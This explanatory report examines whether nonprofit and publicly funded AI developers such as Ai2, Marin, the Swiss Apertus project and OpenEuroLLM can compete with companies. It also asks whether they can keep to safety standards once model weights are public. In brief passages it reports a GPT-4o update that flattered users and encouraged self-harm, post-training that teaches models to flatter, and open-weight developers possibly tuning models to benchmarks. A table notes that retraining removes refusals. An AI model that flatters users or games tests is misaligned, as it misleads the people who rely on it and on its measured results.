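# Can nonprofit and public AI developers compete while keeping safety standards?

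## What open, closed and publicly built AI models are

Most AI models that people use every day come from companies that sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nonprofit institutes, universities, governments and volunteer groups also build models, which are usually smaller and free for anyone to download. It is an open question whether these developers can compete with the companies, and whether they can afford to meet safety standards.

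In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, lost its chief executive, who wanted to do research at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money.

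Governments, meanwhile, were putting more money into AI, though they were buying quite different things. In June the British AI minister announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). The same month the European Commission announced who would build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, 2026, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*). Its contest had called for more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In July Portugal launched an open model for European Portuguese that anyone can use, which Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, describes as the country's first. At the end of October Canada announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere,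 making taxpayers part-owners of the business (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*).

### How developers make a language model

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, the weights determine how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The model writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice and each involve their own safety decisions.

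Developers start by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding what else to leave out. That last choice affects safety. A model trained on a lot of virology may be better at helping someone do dangerous biology, so a developer can remove virology papers, at the risk of also removing material that a medical student would want.

Pretraining, the next stage, uses most of the data and a great deal of computing. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make wrong predictions less likely. This repeats across trillions of words. For the largest models, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and writes fluently but has not been trained in how to answer questions or when to refuse them. Developers make few safety decisions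 during the run, but they may discover problems with earlier ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that bad data filtering may only become apparent at the end of a long run, and that fixing it may require training again from scratch. A developer that can afford only one run cannot retrain.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use. They train it on examples of good answers. They also reward it for the kinds of outputs that people rate highly, and for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Most of the manner that users notice in a model comes from this stage, including its refusals of harmful requests. One known fault of this method is that people tend to rate flattery highly, so models learn to flatter.

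Developers alternate post-training with testing. They check whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and how easily a user can talk it out of its refusals. A developer that plans to publish the weights also has to test what the model could do after other people retrain it. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it retrained copies of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability.

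The developer then releases the model by opening a service or posting files for download. A company that opens a service wraps the model in other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. After release, the only remaining stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer uses computing power, and whoever runs the model pays for it and controls the system around the model. A developer that runs its own service can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts.

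Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that data selection and pretraining have already determined much of what affects a model's safety by the time a developer releases its weights. They also concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research artefacts and because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot reliably keep up the testing and monitoring. The concession is notable because they support open AI, though it also helps their case for more public money.

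### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and puts out text. The hidden procedure may use one language model or several, plus steps before and after, and the user cannot tell which. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of a closed model.

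The same paper defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A user can then see the probability the model gives to every possible next fragment, while a chat window shows only the fragment the model picked. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. Users can run it on their own machines and alter it, but the weights alone do not show what went into making it.

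In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a computer scientist who helps to lead Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution". His institute considers a model open only if it is released with its code, tooling and training data, or with a thorough, auditable account of that data. Outsiders can trace and rebuild a fully open model as well as run it. The standard example is *Olmo 3*, from November 2025. Ai2 published the whole process of making it, so researchers can trace the model back to its training data. In November 2026 Ai2 went further with Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It is releasing snapshots from throughout their training, along with the code and logs, so that researchers can restart from a chosen point and train the model differently.

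People in the field disagree about what counts as "open source" AI. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition many others cite, requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Some argue that training data is the equivalent of a program's source code, since a model's weights are a statistical digest of it. Others answer that privacy, consent and copyright often rule out full release. The paper also reports complaints of "open-washing", in which a firm takes credit for openness while withholding what critics would need to assess the system.

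A fully open model must be available "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published as much as any other developer when it released the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM, but the licence restricts how people may use it. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore places BLOOM one step short of fully open. Forbidding harmful uses in the licence is one of the few safeguards that a developer with no money can afford.

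### Why nobody can take published weights back

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Sites that host models can remove a file, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies on private machines. A developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Meta's licence for its Llama models is revocable, so a law-abiding firm could lose the right to use them but would still have the file.

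Publication also changes which safeguards go on working.

| Safeguard | When the developer applies it | What becomes of it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Before pretraining | It stays, unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Post-training | It holds for ordinary users, but retraining on harmful examples removes it |
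| Filters on requests and answers | Inference | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | Inference | It works only on a service that the developer hosts itself |
| Withdrawing or correcting a faulty model | After release | It reaches only the users who choose to update |

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release and get it right the first time. Staged release partly eases this constraint by letting the developer give the model to progressively larger groups and watch for problems before publishing the weights.

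The same permanence also protects users. In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Landay worries that access to such models can become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, to the detriment of the people who rely on them. No order could have taken offline a model already stored on its users' own computers. Whether permanence is a danger or a protection depends largely on what the model can do, and for a weak model the danger is small.

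### What counts as a public-interest developer

You can't tell who made a model, or why, from how open it is. The open model Kimi K3 comes from a company, and a charity could keep its model's weights secret. We therefore also need to distinguish between kinds of developer.

A public-interest developer is an organisation that trains AI models, owes no return to investors, and has a public or charitable purpose. Owing no return to investors is the more important condition because it identifies developers that no shareholder can press to release a model early or keep a finding secret. Without such a group, there would be no way to ask whether that pressure affects safety. A public-interest developer can still earn money. Apple bought Xnor.ai, a company that grew out of Ai2, for an estimated $200 million in 2020, and Ai2 remained a nonprofit. It can also accept corporate gifts, because a donor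 has no claim on profits, though it may have commercial motives. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation jointly back a $152 million Ai2 project.

Tan and colleagues define "public AI" by public funding, access for everyone, institutions accountable to the public, and commitments from private firms on openness and safety. Their definition covers the computers that run models as well as the organisations that train them. Unlike the two conditions above, it also requires accountability. They count nonprofits among the accountable institutions, which seems generous. Ai2, for example, gets major funding from a fund in the Allen family's network and has Jody Allen on its board, while voters and ministers have no say in what it builds.

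Several well-known developers sit near the edge of the definition:

- **OpenAI** is a company with a nonprofit parent. Outside investors hold stakes in it and expect a return, so it fails the first condition, whatever the parent's charter promises.
- **Nvidia** publishes its Nemotron models with far more documentation than most companies offer. It is still a listed company, and free models give people one more reason to buy its chips.
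- **The Technology Innovation Institute**, which makes the Falcon models, is a research body that the government of Abu Dhabi funds. It has no private investors and a national research mission, so it qualifies, though it is a weak case of public AI, since the public it serves cannot vote its funders out.
- **LawZero**, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, qualifies as well. It is not building a chatbot, so ranking its work against ChatGPT would reveal little.
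- **EUROPA**, the winner of the European contest, fails despite its public backing. The Italian company Domyn leads it, and the contest rules, as the Italian computing centre Cineca summarised them, required a private-sector leader. The same rules required open weights and offered up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year.
- **Cohere** fails too. A government that buys shares is an investor like any other, at least until it says that it does not want its money back.

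BigScience is harder to classify because Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, led it. But the collaboration had no investors, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, Jean Zay, and gave the model away. It fits the definition better than EUROPA, which a company also led.

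## Who builds models in the public interest

Most developers that meet this definition are research collectives, nonprofit institutes, national programmes or consortia. They differ in who makes the decisions, who does the work and whose computers they train on. These arrangements limit what a developer can build, however good its engineers are. For example, a developer that borrows chips has to return them, and a consortium will find it hard to change a plan that 20 partners have signed.

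### What developers say about how they work

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that publish language models. To choose the projects, the researchers started with the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face and kept those that other people had adapted more than 100 times. That list had no community-run projects, so they added some they already knew about. Interviews usually lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher sorted each transcript into themes and another checked the sorting. New themes had mostly stopped appearing after ten interviews, but the team did seven more to widen the range.

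The team picked projects by hand, so the study can show which arrangements exist but not how common they are. The interviewees described their own projects, and one of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which led or built two of the 14 projects. Companies made several of the models, including Meta's Llama, so the findings are not only about public-interest developers.

The developers gave social, economic and technical reasons for their work. Someone at the National Library of Norway said the library releases whatever it legally can because the government pays for it. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, began making datasets because universities there could not afford existing ones. EleutherAI, BigScience and the German project OpenGPT-X set out to recreate OpenAI's early GPT models in the open. Nonprofits and companies shared some motives. The Beijing Academy of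 Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute, said publishing its work helps it recruit people who would otherwise go to industry, and companies wanted the same kind of recognition.

Nearly all the projects keep tight control of the model until it is finished. Outsiders mostly contribute after release, when they can adapt the model, test it or build with it. Pretraining needs detailed planning, rare skills and access to a large computer, and few volunteers can offer any of these. A handful of people can therefore make all the decisions about a model that is later released as fully open.

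### Research collectives

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a chat group on Discord and is now a nonprofit with a small staff. The staff make the final decisions on its two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them, because thousands of people rely on the testing library and a careless change would break their work. Volunteers start their own projects in the group's channels and sometimes lead official ones that the staff are too busy to run. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of small models with snapshots saved throughout training. Ai2 says Pythia has been very useful to researchers, and it designed Olmicro to serve a similar purpose for newer kinds of model.

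LAION, a German nonprofit that also grew out of an online community, is better known for data than for language models. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, contains more than 5 billion links to captioned images. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this dataset.

BigScience was the largest of the collectives. According to Linåker and colleagues, it brought together more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations, who split into working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. Its organisers personally invited 200 to 300 people, then let anyone join. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. But Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working on the project full time, was the only participant that dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and gave its own chief science officer the final decision. The volunteers made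 real contributions, but BigScience probably would not have produced BLOOM without staff paid by a company.

Even with that central control, an EleutherAI developer who watched the process thought that working by committee was "not a great way to govern a research project". The developer said committees were slow and tended to end in compromise. Volunteers also leave when their jobs or lives change, which is why Masakhane eventually hired a community manager.

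Marin is an example of a collective trying to grow. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, aiming to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. Google lent them 512 of its AI chips, called TPUs. Marin works in public from the first day, posting its experiments on GitHub as they happen, predicting how well a large model will turn out before training it, and letting anyone watch the run live.

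The project trained its next model, Marin 32B, on spare Google chips that the company could take back at any moment. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) presents the result as evidence that small teams can train serious models if they have good tools and a stable platform. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a harder process. The model's error rate kept jumping during training, the project had one full-time employee, and the team had to change the model's design partway through and fall back on a steadier set of chips. Hall writes that it "somehow limped across the finish line". Google had donated the chips, so it had a reason to describe the project more favorably, but Google and Hall agree that the finished model was good. Hall concluded that one person on borrowed machines had gone about as far as possible.

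In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that the investor David Siegel and others had set up the year before to bring frontier AI to universities. Marin has since become closer to a nonprofit institute that does its work in public. It has grown from one full-time employee to ten, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) states that the nonprofit now employs every engineer who works on Marin full time. When Hall fell ill before the project's biggest launch so far, the others carried on without him, which he says would have been impossible a year earlier.

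It still depends on gifts of computing. The new run used 768 Nvidia chips, paid for by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Changing donors also took weeks of engineering, because the team had to move all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* how the loan shaped the model. The chips arrived on 15 July and the team wanted the best model it could get by December, which left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Every week the engineers asked whether another week of tuning would give a better result than starting at once. They stayed close to designs that had already worked, because a failed run would have made them miss the deadline.

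Dial justifies this caution by Marin's purpose. A research model that falls slightly short of the best available loses only a little of its value, whereas a model meant to be users' first choice is worth little if it falls short. Pretraining finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each word fragment, a design known as a mixture of experts, which saves a lot of computing. Snowball, a smaller model of the same type, was already out by then. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced its first version on 29 October.

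### Nonprofit institutes

Ai2 has permanent staff and decides for itself what to build, so it doesn't need a committee of volunteers or a new agreement for each model. This also lets it keep improving a model after release, which a team that had returned its borrowed chips could not easily do. After releasing Olmo 3 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, Ai2 continued the last stage of the larger reasoning model's training for another 21 days on 224 chips. It released the improved version, Olmo 3.1, within a month of the original.

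The institute has also been experimenting with how its models process text. Its Olmo Hybrid both looks up exact details in earlier text and keeps a compact running summary of it (Ai2, 2026). The next Olmo, which was in pretraining in October, combines both methods with a mixture of experts. Ai2 has also released the software it uses to train models of that kind.

Google has since repeated the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B on its own chips. This tests openness more rigorously than checking which files a developer has posted, because a missing step or a vague account of the data would have stopped the attempt. Most of the researchers Ai2 wants to help could not afford to repeat the run, so they cannot make full use of that openness.

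An institute's independence has limits too. Linåker and colleagues note that institutes such as Ai2 rely heavily on partners and donors, who gain some influence without formal authority. Ai2's board has already asked whether pursuing the largest models is a good use of donors' money. The late-November releases look consistent with that doubt. Olmicro's models are all small, and the other releases are research and web-browsing tools and a model that works with images. The next Olmo may be much bigger, but Ai2's board alone can decide whether there will be another one after it.

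### National programmes

Switzerland's programme is the most advanced of those described here. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, lead the Swiss AI Initiative together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Their researchers and students work with the centre's engineers and train models on its Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Swisscom, a telecoms company and the initiative's main commercial partner, says the centre and the universities' governing board contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours. That figure covers research on specialised models as well as the main one.

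The initiative released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It trained the model on 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, data, code and training snapshots. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, in the same two sizes, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It added image and audio input and better reasoning. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says the aim is to give organisations something trustworthy to build on, rather than to compete with companies' frontier models. The team has also made 16 smaller models for people with less powerful computers.

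A programme like Apertus has to share its computer with the country's other scientists. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and that its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges some debate about this. Version 2.0 is due in 2027 and will presumably need more computing.

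AI Singapore, based at the National University of Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models for 13 languages and dialects of Southeast Asia. Being part of a university makes it cautious, so most outside contributions need a contract that sets out what each party will provide. However, a developer there told Linåker and colleagues that partners often do far more than they agreed to. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION itself, then based later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It describes its job as getting a model "70% complete" and letting others do the rest. The Indonesian company GoTo, for example, turned SEA-LION into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese, Sundanese and Indonesian.

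Other countries are developing their own models. Japan's National Institute of Informatics runs LLM-jp, a project that released a 172-billion-parameter model and its training data in December 2024. In 2025, Spain's ALIA programme published a 40-billion-parameter model that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. Portugal followed with Amália this year. India (BharatGen), the Netherlands (GPT-NL) and a group of Latin American countries (LatamGPT) also have programmes.

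Skilled people are scarcer than the number of programmes suggests. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 3,500 people in its Discord community, 100 of them active, but its small internal team does the training. One member doubted that Poland had many more experts at that level. Universities also find it hard to keep such people. When builders of open models met in Lausanne in 2026, they complained that academic careers reward papers, while much of the work on a large model is engineering that never leads to a publication. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* records a suggestion that universities treat these engineers as full contributors to the science instead of support staff. This would not require much money, but universities would have to change how they promote people.

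### Consortia

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of about 20 European organisations with European Union funding. Its members include universities in cities such as Prague and Oslo, research centres in Barcelona and Jülich, and companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. Although the companies have investors, the consortium itself has none, so it counts as a public-interest developer, as BigScience does.

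OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 and released its first official model, Prelude 9B, in early December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes training the model on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, using about 10 trillion word fragments in 35 languages. The consortium has published the model, the code, the logs and most of the data, with material from the last phase of pretraining still to come. Prelude is only a base model, and KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) warns that anyone hoping for a European chat assistant will be disappointed, but says the published data will be valuable to firms that must check where a model's knowledge came from. A version for dialogue should follow within weeks, and OpenEuroLLM has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters.

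It is too early to say how well this consortium works, but OpenGPT-X, a German predecessor, shows the usual difficulty. A grant agreement commits partners to a plan, while the state of the art changes several times during the grant. It also protects partners from one another and lets competitors cooperate. The OpenGPT-X agreement fixed the roles of ten organisations. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute, was in charge, and the technical university in Dresden handled testing. A Fraunhofer developer and his supervisor had started writing the proposal in 2021 because they wanted an open version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. By the time the consortium released Teuken-7B in late 2024, OpenAI had long since moved on to newer models.

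The table lists each developer's newest language model as of early December 2026, with BLOOM for comparison. AI Singapore maintains versions of SEA-LION built on several base models, so the table shows the one built on Apertus.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Openness | Host computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Weights, data and code, but the licence restricts use | Jean Zay, France |
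| Marin | Snowball v0.1 (October 2026) | 67 billion, of which 2 billion active at a time | Fully open | Google TPUs |
| Ai2 | Olmicro (November 2026); the largest Olmo is 3.1 (December 2025) | Up to 2.7 billion; 32 billion | Fully open | GPU cluster |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | 8 billion and 70 billion | Fully open | Alps, Switzerland |
| AI Singapore | SEA-LION on Apertus | Same as the Apertus model used | Built on a fully open model | Alps, for the original pretraining |
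| OpenEuroLLM | Prelude 9B (December 2026) | 9 billion | Fully open, with some data to follow | Leonardo, Italy |

### How Europe divides its computing time

Around 50 open-model initiatives and organisations from around the world met in Geneva in 2025, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Europe has an especially large number of them relative to its computing capacity. Teuken, Prelude and the planned EUROPA model all aim to cover the EU's 24 official languages. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also have national projects, and Switzerland, outside the EU, has Apertus.

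Splitting computing time this way makes every model smaller. As a rule of thumb, a training run needs computing in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. If ten projects divide a machine's time equally, and each reduces model size and text by the same factor, each can train a model about a third as large as a single joint project could, on about a third as much text. The loss matters more when the projects train on similar material. About 80% of Prelude's training data is English, mathematics and code, so a country that used a similar mix for its own model would spend four fifths of its computing on material that its neighbours had already covered.

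Some institutions also work on more than one project. Fraunhofer IAIS led OpenGPT-X and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA's model, and both belong to OpenEuroLLM. So Europe is dividing its few experienced teams as well as its machines. Much practical knowledge, including which experiments failed, never gets into papers, so the Lausanne builders thought that teams were repeating one another's work. Marin partly addresses this by posting everything as it happens.

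There is a reasonable case for having several models. A government may not want to depend on a neighbour for something it considers essential, especially after the American export order that took two Anthropic models offline. Rules on data and copyright vary between countries. Separate projects also train more people, and contributors to BigScience later took their code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. These are good arguments for keeping several skilled teams in Europe, but weaker ones for having each team pretrain its own small model from scratch.

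At Lausanne, some builders proposed a coalition, which they nicknamed a "NATO of AI", that would pool computers where this made sense and agree on common technical standards. It would be hard to run because many supercomputing centres have been slow to adopt the software that lets a project move easily between machines, and each centre has its own users to satisfy. Marin has built a scheduler that spreads its jobs over chips in different parts of the world, so at least the technical part is feasible.

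### Building on someone else's model

AI Singapore has obtained most of the benefit without a treaty. It has made versions of SEA-LION based on Llama and Gemma, and another by adapting Apertus to several Southeast Asian languages. The Swiss had already paid for the pretraining, so Singapore needed only the much smaller amount of computing required to adapt the model. According to Swissinfo, AI Singapore did this independently, so the two programmes did not have to agree on a budget or a timetable.

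AI Singapore chose Apertus over a company's model because so few models are truly open and researchers often need to know exactly what data went into one, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo. The Polish team at SpeakLeash, by contrast, based its Bielik models on Mistral's. The licence matters too, and Apertus's lets anyone use the model, including for business. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group could not apply for access to Llama because of being in mainland China, the developer told Linåker and colleagues.

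Adapting an existing model has drawbacks. The new model starts with the original's weaknesses, and Teo acknowledges that full openness rules out some useful data and so reduces performance. A base model may also suit some languages better than others. AI Singapore found that Gemma worked well for its region partly because of how Gemma's tokenizer splits words, which is hard to change once a model is finished. AI Singapore keeps several versions to protect itself against the faults of any one.

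Someone also has to keep paying to train foundation models, or national programmes will have nothing to adapt. Still, Europe does not need a separate one for each language. OpenEuroLLM made its own tokenizer for European languages and intends Prelude as a starting point for further training. Prelude's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, and some of its data came from Ai2 and Nvidia. A Dutch or Portuguese team could train such a model further on text in its own language and have native speakers check the results. The team would give up some control over the original training data, but could still inspect it if it is public.

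## What competing means, and how far behind these models are

Whether public-interest developers can compete depends on what someone wants a model for. A Dutch or Portuguese team that needs a base model for its own language won't mind much if that model is worse than ChatGPT at programming, but a software company would.

A developer may try to match the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. It may try to match other models of the same size, which matters to people whose computers can only run small ones. It may aim to be the best choice for one job, such as translating official letters, or it may supply models, data and tools that other people build on. Public-interest developers are far behind the frontier, but they have been the best choice for a few jobs, and almost no one else supplies models that researchers can inspect completely.

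### Matching the frontier

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In five of them, the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself using software tools. One of these five has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, and each result is graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change, according to Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. In another, the model has to produce the spreadsheets, memos and presentations that an office project would need. The other four tests cover factual recall, long professional documents, difficult academic questions and research-level physics, and none of the nine measures translation.

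The table shows scores from November 2026. The open models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, the German edition of its comparison of open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Developer | Openness | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | Not public | 65 |
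| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 552 billion (16 billion active) | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open-weight | 1.1 trillion (52 billion active) | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Open-weight | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | MBZUAI, a university | Fully open, by the developer's description | 375 billion (23 billion active) | 18 |
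| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | Fully open | 70 billion | None |
| Olmo 3.1 | Ai2 | Fully open | 32 billion | None |

K2 Horizon comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which counts as a public-interest developer for the same reasons as the city's Technology Innovation Institute. MBZUAI (2026) launched the model in September and called it fully open. But at first the university published only the finished weights of the largest version and promised to release the data and training code later, according to Hugging Face's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B*. K2 Horizon scored 18 in Artificial Analysis's comparison, the highest of any public-interest model but 47 points below Claude.

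Apertus and Olmo have no current score. Artificial Analysis notes that no public service offers the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus through an API, and the same is true of Olmo 3.1. Testers would have to run these models on their own machines, which may be why nobody has given them the new tests.

Olmo 3.1 does have scores from older versions of the index, now found mainly on sites that copy them. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 13.9, and Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 7.1 for what it calls the previous version. In MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had 51.5. Olmo was far behind both models on either figure, though the comparison is rough because the sites may not have copied the same version.

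Its results on individual tests are more informative. LLMBase lists 77% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and 59% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. But Opper lists 0% on each of three tests that involve working at a computer's command line, simulated technical support, and long documents. The documents in the last test can be up to 100,000 word fragments long, while Olmo can take in about 65,000 at once, according to course notes by tsamardzic. So Olmo can often solve a problem that fits on a page, but it can't yet do the longer jobs that companies now sell their models for. Most of the tests in the current index involve such jobs, so Olmo would probably do badly on it.

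These results may seem to conflict with reports that open AI is only a few months behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months. A lag of this kind is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. Using this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026, down from nearly ten months at the end of 2024.

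Other estimates are close to these. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, which gives more weight to harder tests, and estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on tests, so the real gap may be larger.

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points, which changes whenever the tests do. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the version of the index then in use. By November, with new tests and newer models, the gap was 19 points. Raschka's three-month lag is consistent with a 19-point gap if the best closed models have been improving quickly.

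Little of this evidence applies to public-interest developers, because companies build the leading open-weight models. The eight highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis's comparison all come from companies, and K2 Horizon shares ninth place with a model from the company Reflection. Moonshot has investors and sells access to Kimi, so its short lag is good evidence that a well-funded company can publish its weights and stay near the frontier. A university with a share of a public supercomputer is in a very different position. The leading open-weight models are also limited substitutes for fully open ones. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

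Public-interest developers have matched closed models before. Tan and colleagues write that community-built models linking pictures or sounds to text, including OpenCLIP and LAION's CLAP, equalled or beat similar models from closed laboratories at release. One of the paper's authors works with LAION, but the claim is plausible because these models were much smaller than today's leading language models. Matching closed language models now would cost far more.

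### Matching models of the same size

Many organisations can't use the largest models even when the weights are free, because they lack the hardware. On the September index, Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fitted on a single AI chip scored 23 points below. An office that has to keep documents on its own machines would therefore compare the models it can run there.

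K2 Horizon does respectably on this measure. It ties Reflection's Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion parameters and also uses 23 billion at a time, and beats Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 14. Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 31 on what appears to be an earlier version of the index, when the median for comparable models was 18.

K2 Horizon is still well behind the best models in its class. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 and uses fewer parameters for each word fragment, though it has about 50% more in total. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 with about a fourteenth of K2 Horizon's parameters. The university itself reported more favorable results at launch, saying K2 Horizon matched or beat open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on agent tasks. In Artificial Analysis's broader comparison, two models about 2.6 times its size, from Xiaomi and Mistral, scored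 30 and 26.

Apertus compares less well. Swissinfo reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in the team's own published results, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5 is better, but users still find it weaker than its rivals at agent tasks.

Some of this may result from the team's deliberate choices. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for current models. That leaves less room for the English text, mathematics and code that improve scores on most tests. Full openness also reduces performance somewhat by ruling out useful data, as Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo.

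Openness can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo is also fully open and appears to be stronger with less than half the parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, tsamardzic's notes list Apertus 70B at 65.2% and Olmo 3 32B Think at 86.4%. Olmo has an advantage because it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Results also vary with who runs the test. The developers of EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, reported 67.9% for Apertus and 80.1% for Olmo 3.1, a gap of about 12 points instead of 21. Their own 22-billion-parameter model scored 69.8%, slightly higher than Apertus with less than a third of the parameters.

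### Winning a particular use

A model can be far behind the frontier and still be good enough for a job. Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months," he told Swissinfo. This is one person's judgement, but Artificialy has no obvious reason to run Apertus down, since it builds products on the model despite the gap. Damiano Binaghi, the firm's head of deep learning, says it isn't doing so as charity.

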